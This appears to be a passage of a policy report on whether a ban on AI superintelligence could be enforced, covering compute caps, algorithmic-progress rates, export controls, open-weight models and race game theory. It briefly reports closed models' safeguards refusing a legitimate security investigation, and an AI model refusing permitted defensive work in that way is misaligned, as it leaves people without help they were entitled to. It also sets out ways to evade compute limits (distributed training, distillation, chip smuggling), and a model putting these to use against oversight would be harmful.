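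Asked how this would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. According to Schlangen, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". If the law used that definition, a company could evade the ban by having one employee approve each step. A definition based on how much AI speeds up research would be harder to evade, but violations would also be harder to prove. Even METR's staff, with unusual access to Anthropic, could only place the company's speed-up within a wide range. A skinny bill would have fewer parts to argue over, but it would depend on this definition, which would be among the hardest to write.

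Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a similar plan in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards in place, and offenders could face criminal charges, as Stan (2026) reports from CNBC in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a comprehensive bill to regulate the AI industry. Khanna would face the same question of how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement.

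A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a deal with China to end the AI race, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The sponsors hoped that Democrats would make the bill a top priority if they won Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Tom's Guide reported three days after the elections that the bill was still in committee. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. It would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

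## Do limits on chips keep working as training gets cheaper?

To enforce a limit on training compute, a government has to know who has enough chips to break it. Developers also need less compute every year to reach the same ability, so a limit that prevents a dangerous model today may not prevent an equally dangerous one in a few years.

### Why chips are easier to control than anything else

Large numbers of advanced chips are much harder to hide than files or published methods. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. At $30,000 each, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s would cost $3 billion. With cooling and networking, they would draw roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes, so the local power company would know about them.

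The chips also depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones. They need a special kind of fast memory, which three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply in quantity. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML makes. A government with access to these companies' order books would know where most new chips were going. New ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature, so Barnett doesn't expect anyone to find a cheap alternative to these factories soon.

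He thinks it would be considerably harder to find chips that companies have already sold. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, mainly in the United States, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A small untracked share also matters more as the total grows. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, 1 percent of the stock in three years will have as much computing power as 36 percent of today's stock.

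### How a fixed limit decays

Suppose a model needs C operations to train, the law sets a cap of L operations, and the computing needed to reach the same ability falls r-fold each year. After t years, a developer needs only C ÷ r^t. This falls to the cap when:

t = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln(r)

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill apparently starts at 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of that. How long such a cap would keep developers from reproducing Grok 4's abilities depends on r, and published estimates of r differ enormously:

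| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years until Grok 4's abilities fit under the cap | Date, counting from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 | Early 2029 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | September 2027 |
| 16-fold | 1.4 | December 2026 |
| 60-fold | Just under 1 | June 2026 |

A cap ten times lower, like the one in MIRI's agreement, would last another 2.1 years at the slowest of these rates but less than seven months at the fastest.

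Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the 3-fold rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. From more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard collections of text, they found that the computing needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months). The estimate covers only pretraining, not improvements in post-training, which have since become much more important.

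Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6-fold. They combined 38 tests into a single score for each model and then separated the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is what a developer gains from more computing with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore cut the computing needed by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. But the estimate of k came from only three families of models, and depending on the family, the estimated yearly improvement ranged from none to 50-fold.

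The two fastest rates are from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he measured how fast the least computing anyone had used to reach each level of ability fell. The median level showed a 16-fold drop per year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data showed a drop of about 60-fold. Unlike the 3-fold estimate, these rates include post-training and distillation. They also measure how quickly followers catch up with what a leader has already done, which may be much faster than the leader could have improved on the same computing budget.

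Scher's own best guess, taking other studies into account, was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the method could not be reliable if its results ranged from less than 2-fold to more than 19,000-fold. The reader also suspected that developers had tuned the newer models to do well on the tests. Even so, the two made similar forecasts for the following year, with the reader expecting a 13-fold fall and Scher a 20-fold one.

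Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these studies. Its author, who worked on the 3-fold estimate, now guesses about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At 10-fold, the cap in the example lasts 1.7 years, and across his interval it lasts from 1 to 5.6 years. Price data suggests a rate in the lower part of that range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a hard science test falls 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. However, the price of using a model may not fall at the same rate as the computing needed to train one.

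In Scher's data, Grok 4 scored at least 65 on the index he used, and DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp passed the same mark twelve weeks later with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would therefore not have stopped others from matching Grok 4's score for even three months. The comparison is rough, because the figure for Grok 4's computing is uncertain enough that Scher left the model out of his main results, and two models with similar scores may not be able to do all the same things. xAI also probably used far more computing than it needed. But C in the formula should be the smallest amount that would have been enough, and nobody knows that amount until someone manages with less. A government that set its cap at a fiftieth of the largest known training run could therefore expect the cap to work for years when it would work for only months.

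Officials could keep lowering the cap, but to cancel out a 3-fold yearly improvement, they would have to cut it to a third each year. After five years, a cap of 10^25 would be about 4 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s can do that much computing in a month, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller machines, and the law would cover many harmless projects. Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with 3-fold better methods each year, this means an ability that takes a $12 million to $56 million run today would cost between $200,000 and $950,000 in three years.

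### Whether a ban would slow the improvement

Researchers measured all these rates while anyone was free to look for better methods and companies were buying more chips every year. A ban on research or a limit on chips would probably lower the rates.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to expect this. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find the inventions responsible. On small models, the inventions they tested improved efficiency less than 10-fold in total, and they estimate that the untested ones added less than another 10-fold. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that save more computing the larger the model is. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which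 today's language models use. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the team could reconstruct.

If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from companies putting more computing power behind a few old ones, which a cap on training would stop. But the team could afford to train only tiny models, and Epoch AI points out that the team extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude. The team also ran no experiments on better data or post-training, and Epoch AI suspects that better data is behind much of the recent progress.

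*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the idea that the frontier depends heavily on scale. Over the period it covers, the computing used to train the top models rose almost 5,000-fold, far more than its estimates of the gains from shared methods and company secrets. Over the same period, the least computing used by any model that reached a modest score on one test fell 50-fold. A cap would therefore probably do more to hold back the frontier than to stop other developers from reaching lower levels.

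*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. In the paper's model, halving the growth of computing also halves the growth of time horizons. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, growth in computing slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

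Their equation for better methods can also be used to estimate the effect of a freeze on chips:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of methods, E is the computing that researchers use for experiments, λ is how strongly experiments drive progress, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E stops growing, methods keep improving but at a falling percentage rate. With β at 1, the rate halves every time efficiency doubles. Solving the equation for a constant E gives a new version of the decay formula:

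t = ((C ÷ L)^β − 1) ÷ (β × ln(r))

Nobody knows β with any confidence, so the values here are only illustrations. The cap is again a fiftieth of what the model needs:

| Yearly fall before the freeze | Years if computing keeps growing | Years after a freeze, β = 0.5 | Years after a freeze, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 | 11 | 45 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | 6.8 | 27 |
| 16-fold | 1.4 | 4.4 | 18 |
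| 60-fold | Just under 1 | 3 | 12 |

So a freeze could make a cap last several times longer, but it would have to be a freeze on chips. If the law limited only the size of each training run, developers could use their growing stock of chips for more and more small experiments.

The result also depends on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that only computing for experiments limits research, which now looks doubtful. In their model, having better or more researchers makes no difference, even if those researchers are AI systems. METR's finding that AI roughly doubled Anthropic's pace suggests that it can make a difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes instead that research becomes more productive as AI improves. In its model, the same amount of computing produces progress ten times as fast once AI surpasses human experts in every field of science as it did when AI could only automate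 machine learning engineering. Progress would then speed up even with a fixed number of chips. No government has ever frozen the supply of chips, so neither assumption has been tested under those conditions.

### Why chip limits may need a research ban

Many useful ideas took little computing to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if a law had limited every research team to eight H100s. MIRI's agreement would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored.

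Barnett probably underestimates the computing that researchers used, since papers rarely report failed experiments and confirming that an idea still works at scale can take far larger runs. But researchers who were short of chips would find ways to use less computing. Among the improvements that took a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical new idea will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and limits on chips will then slow research more than they would have in the past.

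These findings can be reconciled with Gundlach's. A small team can invent something like the transformer, but most of the benefit goes to whoever can train a very large model with it. Under a strict cap, people could keep discovering such ideas but couldn't fully exploit them. The danger is that the ideas would accumulate and some would work well even in training runs below the cap.

Barnett concludes that limits on chips alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the search for better methods. In *The Closing Window*, he says that governments would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, writing on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever." Even if nobody could build new models, people could study existing ones to learn how to design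 more efficient algorithms.

A research ban might have some chance of working, because few people can currently advance the frontier, and a government would find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. That advantage would disappear if AI could do the research, because a government that can interview a few thousand scientists cannot do much about copies of a model running on servers.

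### Ways around the limit

Distillation can save a great deal of computing. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took about 3 percent as much computing to train. A saving of that size would use up most of the 50-fold margin in the example. But a student model needs a teacher, so distillation mainly helps developers reproduce abilities that already exist. If a ban stopped the training of more powerful models, there would be no new teachers, and catch-up rates like Scher's would be of little use for predicting how soon someone could go beyond today's best models. The exception is models that companies have built but not released. Anyone who stole one, or collected enough of its outputs, could train a copy with relatively little computing.

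Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models needed about a tenth of the training compute to reach a given score on some science and mathematics tests. At an underlying rate of 3-fold a year, another jump of that size would shorten the 3.6 years by 2.1. (The 16-fold and 60-fold rates already include some of this gain.) But long reasoning also takes computing power, so a model that was dangerous only when it reasoned at great length might need a large cluster that inspectors were already watching.

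A developer could also split one training run across many small sites, each legal on its own. Chips normally have to exchange data constantly during training, which is why companies put them in one building. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies exchange updates. The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the 10^25 cap, but frontier companies and smaller groups have continued to publish improvements.

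Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Assuming no efficiency is lost by spreading out the work, a developer would need 1,000 such clusters, costing about $500 million, to match Grok 4's training compute in that time, which would be difficult to keep secret. But if the compute needed to reach the same level of ability fell 3-fold each year, 37 clusters costing less than $20 million would be enough after three years. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites. He admits that skilled adversaries might hide the traffic, and that smaller limits would make the monitoring more intrusive.

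### What American export controls have shown

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of chip limits, although they aimed to hold back one country rather than to stop frontier AI.

The US rules on selling chips to China have changed repeatedly. Nvidia responded to the original rules with the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The government banned that too a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, said in July that it would allow them again, and agreed in August to let them go ahead in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.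 Nvidia's commercial interests and Trump's hopes for a trade deal were enough to loosen the controls within months, and a ban meant to last for decades would face the same kinds of pressure.

Smugglers got around the rules too. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If one organisation had 140,000 H100s and ran them at 35 percent of their peak speed, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about four months. Even 10,000 would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, but a secret project would not need most of them. Barnett wants new chips to report their location and to stop working if anyone disables the reporting. He would also have small customers rent computing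 over the internet instead of buying chips. Neither measure would affect chips that have already been smuggled.

The controls did not stop Chinese companies from building good models. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses V3 as a real-world case in examining whether AI can advance with a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The controls may explain some of that gap, but Chinese companies were behind before the controls began, and nobody can observe how close they would be without them. The chip shortage seems to have hurt them more in serving customers than in training models. Moonshot AI, for example, had to stop taking subscriptions for Kimi K3. Barnett expected something like this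 in 2025, when he wrote that rival countries probably already had enough hardware to keep improving their methods.

This is only weak evidence against a worldwide cap, because a cap would also stop American companies from advancing, leaving Chinese developers without new American advances to learn from. Chinese developers could also legally rent American chips in other countries for much of this period. The smuggling and the policy reversals are more worrying for supporters of a ban, because both could happen under a treaty.

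The controls also gave China a strong reason to make its own chips. Huawei already sells AI chips that a Chinese manufacturer produces without ASML's best machines. These chips are less efficient than Nvidia's and harder to make in large numbers, but every improvement reduces what the American, Dutch and Taiwanese governments can achieve by controlling their own companies. If China can make enough chips for itself, limiting AI chips worldwide will require the Chinese government's agreement.

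## What can be done about models already released?

Limits on chips can slow the training of new models, but they do little about a model that people have already downloaded. When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could obey because it held the weights and every user went through its servers. Moonshot AI could not do the same with Kimi K3, because deleting the file from its own pages would leave everyone else's copies working.

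*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The Biden administration accepted this limit in January 2025 when it exempted published weights from its export controls, according to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (WilmerHale, 2025). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites May 2026 research showing that users can quickly remove a released model's safeguards.

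However, publishing a model makes only its current level of ability permanently available. A copy of Kimi K3 will be no better in 2030 than it is today unless somebody trains it further or gives it better tools. How much control governments have lost therefore depends on how good the released models are.

### How far released models trail the frontier

Uren reports that in July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI warned that its figure covers only cyber tasks, so the gap could be smaller or larger in biology or AI research.

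National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. That is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. CAISI called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time and judged it about level overall with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then roughly six months old.

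Kimi K3 overtook it within weeks. Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Two independent indexes ranked it second and third in the world, and it came first in a test of building web pages. Moonshot AI said Kimi K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models." These rankings measure different skills, so they can't be converted into a lag in months.

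All these comparisons are with closed models that companies had released. Anthropic also has stronger models that it has not released, so the gap between what the public can download and what the leading companies have is larger.

The gap gives defenders an adaptation buffer, the time between an ability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind, one capable of a similar attack would arrive between about November 2026 and February 2027. It might take longer, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved. A government that wants to prevent such a release has to act before then.

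### Keeping a model out of the economy

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI, has argued that a government can keep a model out of the economy without erasing it. A government could ban cloud companies from hosting the model, businesses from using it, or anyone from selling products built on it.

Such a ban could affect much of the models' use, because large companies handle a lot of it. Chinese models process roughly 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, an American service that routes customers' requests to different models. If Congress banned hosting, OpenRouter would have to drop the Chinese models, and most of its customers would probably switch to legal ones. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies.

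Large businesses are also fairly easy to question. During a seven-month congressional investigation, Airbnb said it uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash said it had approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one of Moonshot AI's. Even so, the investigators concluded that it is difficult to track how widely Chinese models are used in America.

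Derivatives like Anysphere's are the hardest part to write into law. When a company trains a Chinese model further on its own data, the result is partly new, and legislators would have to say how much further training makes it a different model. A model's origin also isn't always obvious. People who looked at the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, found that it was built on DeepSeek's V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model uses one of Alibaba's models.

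So Mollick is largely right about the economy, at least where businesses are large and law-abiding. But a ban on business use would do little against the people who worry governments most. Amodei, writing for Anthropic in late July 2026, objected that such a ban would not reduce the risk of cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." Keeping Chinese models out of hospitals and banks might still be worthwhile for other reasons, if the models contained hidden flaws or if Beijing could use American dependence on them as leverage.

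A ban would also take the models away from defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because the models could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the sensitive data had to leave them. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. A licence for security teams could preserve this use, but somebody would have to decide quickly who qualifies.

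A government can also leave the models alone and punish people who do harm with them. The Atlantic Council recommends this approach, which it calls regulating "conduct, not code", and suggests prosecuting credential fraud and the theft of trade secrets. This works where the police can find the offender and the victim can recover, but it is often slow. Two hackers who took part in a 2024 breach of London's transport network were sentenced to prison only in July 2026. A sentence two years after an engineered pandemic would be of little use.

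### The laws an American government could use

The US government has several legal tools for keeping Chinese models out, but none suits the task well. The Entity List, a trade blacklist, requires American companies to get a licence before they export controlled goods to the firms on it. Listing a developer can cut it off from American chips, but doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading its weights.

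The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with foreign companies during a national emergency. However, Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from the act, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights fall under the exemption. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

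Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that if a Chinese developer steals an American company's intellectual property, the company should go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. This may not work for downloaded models, because a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's power covers material things, not data that arrives electronically.

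A better option, according to the same article, is to make safety testing a condition of selling any AI model in the United States, whatever country it comes from. China similarly requires developers to show its internet regulator that a model meets the country's content rules before they offer it to the public. CAISI's parent agency has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, so such testing is practical. A model that failed could lose access to the American market, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have it.

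Congress could remove some of these obstacles with a new law, but other countries might still refuse to follow it. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. For Japan or Singapore, it is an advantage that nobody can recall a downloaded model, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, raised the danger of such a shutoff at the G7 summit in June, after the order against Anthropic.

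### What happened when Italy banned ChatGPT

Economists have measured the effect of one national ban on a widely used AI service. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said the company had no legal basis for using so much personal data in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

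David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

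Suppose output in Italy fell from 10 to 4 while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 9 because of a holiday. The method would attribute a fall of 5 to the ban, because it assumes that without the ban, Italian output would have changed as it did elsewhere.

Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Using data on Google searches and on Tor, software that hides where an internet user is, they also found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools for getting around blocks. Some of the quick recovery therefore probably came from people evading the ban rather than learning to work without ChatGPT.

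The 50 percent figure deserves some caution because it covers only two days, and because GitHub output measures the quantity of code better than its value. A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

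Italy's experience counts against Mollick's point for individuals, who can evade a ban in days. But a bank with a compliance department is much less likely to tell its staff to get around a ban with Tor.

The study cannot show whether a ban on development would work. OpenAI went on training models throughout, and Italians could use Tor to get around the block because the service was still running in neighbouring countries. If a ban had prevented anyone from training a model, there would have been no service to reach. The study also cannot show what people would lose if AI stopped improving for decades, because it covers only a four-week interruption to a service that was four months old.

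### The American dispute over Chinese models

The idea of banning open-weight models in America is older than Kimi K3. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that policymakers in Washington had been debating such a ban a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that he suggested the administration opposed export controls on open weights. The Decoder reports that the Commerce Department nevertheless drafted rules that summer to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models.

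The argument became public with Kimi K3. Officials considered sanctions and also considered forbidding American cloud companies to do business with Chinese makers of open models. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions, who described something "slower and more durable" than a ban: purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting, and public pressure on American companies that used the models.

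The administration's main public complaint was distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable model in a covert, large-scale operation. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) also quotes him defending ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Moonshot denied the accusation and credited its own changes to the model's architecture. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too recently to have had much effect. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a direct competitor, also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

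American companies that use open models objected to the threatened restrictions. On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others published a second letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", ComplexDiscovery reports. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

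The second letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, also makes a safety argument. Its signatories say closed AI creates a few single points of failure, whereas open weights let many researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan have a similar worry about relying on too few models. The signatories also had commercial reasons to support open weights, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computing power.

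Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones were "a public good". He wanted the government to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he thought a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign would take years.

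Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He argues that distillation is a form of learning, not theft, and that Anthropic is in a poor position to complain because it had to pay a large settlement over a library of pirated books. He also thinks restrictions would leave the rest of the world building on Chinese tools.

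The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle what the policy should be. Masnick also says claims about Kimi K3 and distillation seem exaggerated. If he is right, stopping distillation would not take away what makes the model good. Amodei's measures could still hurt Chinese open developers badly, mainly because he would also deny them chips. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, would benefit from weaker competition whatever its motives.

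After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed down and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder, citing the New York Times. Its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release excluded open models, although officials told companies on 4 August that they might include them later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. On 20 November, two Republican House committee chairmen urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, which would leave most private companies free to use them.

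If more American companies release strong open models as a result, there will be more models that nobody can recall. The policy may reduce dependence on China, but it makes a later ban on possession even less practical.

### Stopping the next release

Governments still have the most influence before a developer publishes a model's weights. In the United States, Congress could require developers to pass safety tests first. Amodei thinks such tests would have to be global to be effective, and that limited cooperation with China is possible because AI-made biological weapons threaten China too. He also mentions research on training models in separable modules, which is still only a promising idea but might one day make open weights safer.

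Washington can make Kimi K4 harder to train, though it cannot order Moonshot AI to keep the model private. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centers that give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Even at the top of Denain and Wu's range for utilisation, that many chips would take about 12 years to do 10^26 operations. The threshold applies across linked data centers, so a developer could not easily avoid it by splitting the work among several sites.

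The rule may already be having an effect. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, sources told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027. Z.ai has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, reportedly in part because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. If so, distillation mattered more to at least some Chinese developers than Masnick suggests. But the sources are anonymous, and companies miss release dates for many reasons.

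Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows post-training and smaller updates, while limits on computing affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Neither measure stops a developer from publishing the models it manages to train. Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released in late November, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

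China's government could stop these releases directly. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the export rules Beijing proposed in October as a sign that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. Uren suspects that Beijing will grow uncomfortable with letting anyone download models that can hack. But open models have won Chinese companies users around the world. In July, the United States and China also signed a statement by 21 Asia-Pacific economies backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Even if Beijing stopped every Chinese release, Mistral could still publish open models from France.

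## Would rival states keep to a ban?

A government can stop developers on its own territory, but those elsewhere remain free to continue. Whether rival states would keep to a shared ban depends on how dangerous their governments believe superintelligence is. If they believe it is fairly safe, each state would gain by cheating whatever the other did, so neither would keep to the ban, as many people expect. If they believe it is dangerous enough, even a state that was sure to win the race would do better if nobody raced.

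### When racing pays

Imagine two states that each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that builds it first and keeps control gains W. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs L. With p as the chance of catastrophe, a state that is certain to win can expect:

value of racing = (1 − p) × W − p × L

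When p, the probability that racing ends in catastrophe, is tiny, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. But a state does better by holding back once p exceeds W ÷ (W + L), where W is the benefit of winning and L is the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this argument and describes even a ratio of 99 as plausible, which would lower the threshold to 1 percent.

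Above the threshold, the contest is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to wander off should go after a rabbit. The table shows what a state can expect if W is 1, L is 9, losing to a rival that keeps control costs 1, and both have an equal chance of winning when both race:

| Who races | Result at 5 percent risk | Result at 20 percent risk |
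|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0 | 0 |
| This state only | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both states | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| The rival only | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the state does better by racing whether or not its rival races. At 20 percent, it should hold back if its rival does, but race if its rival races. Holding back alone would not make it safer, because the rival's system could cause the same catastrophe.

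Nobody can measure W or L, and leaders may not weigh them as a strategist would. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might accept considerable risk to get superintelligence if they saw it as a chance to escape ageing and death.

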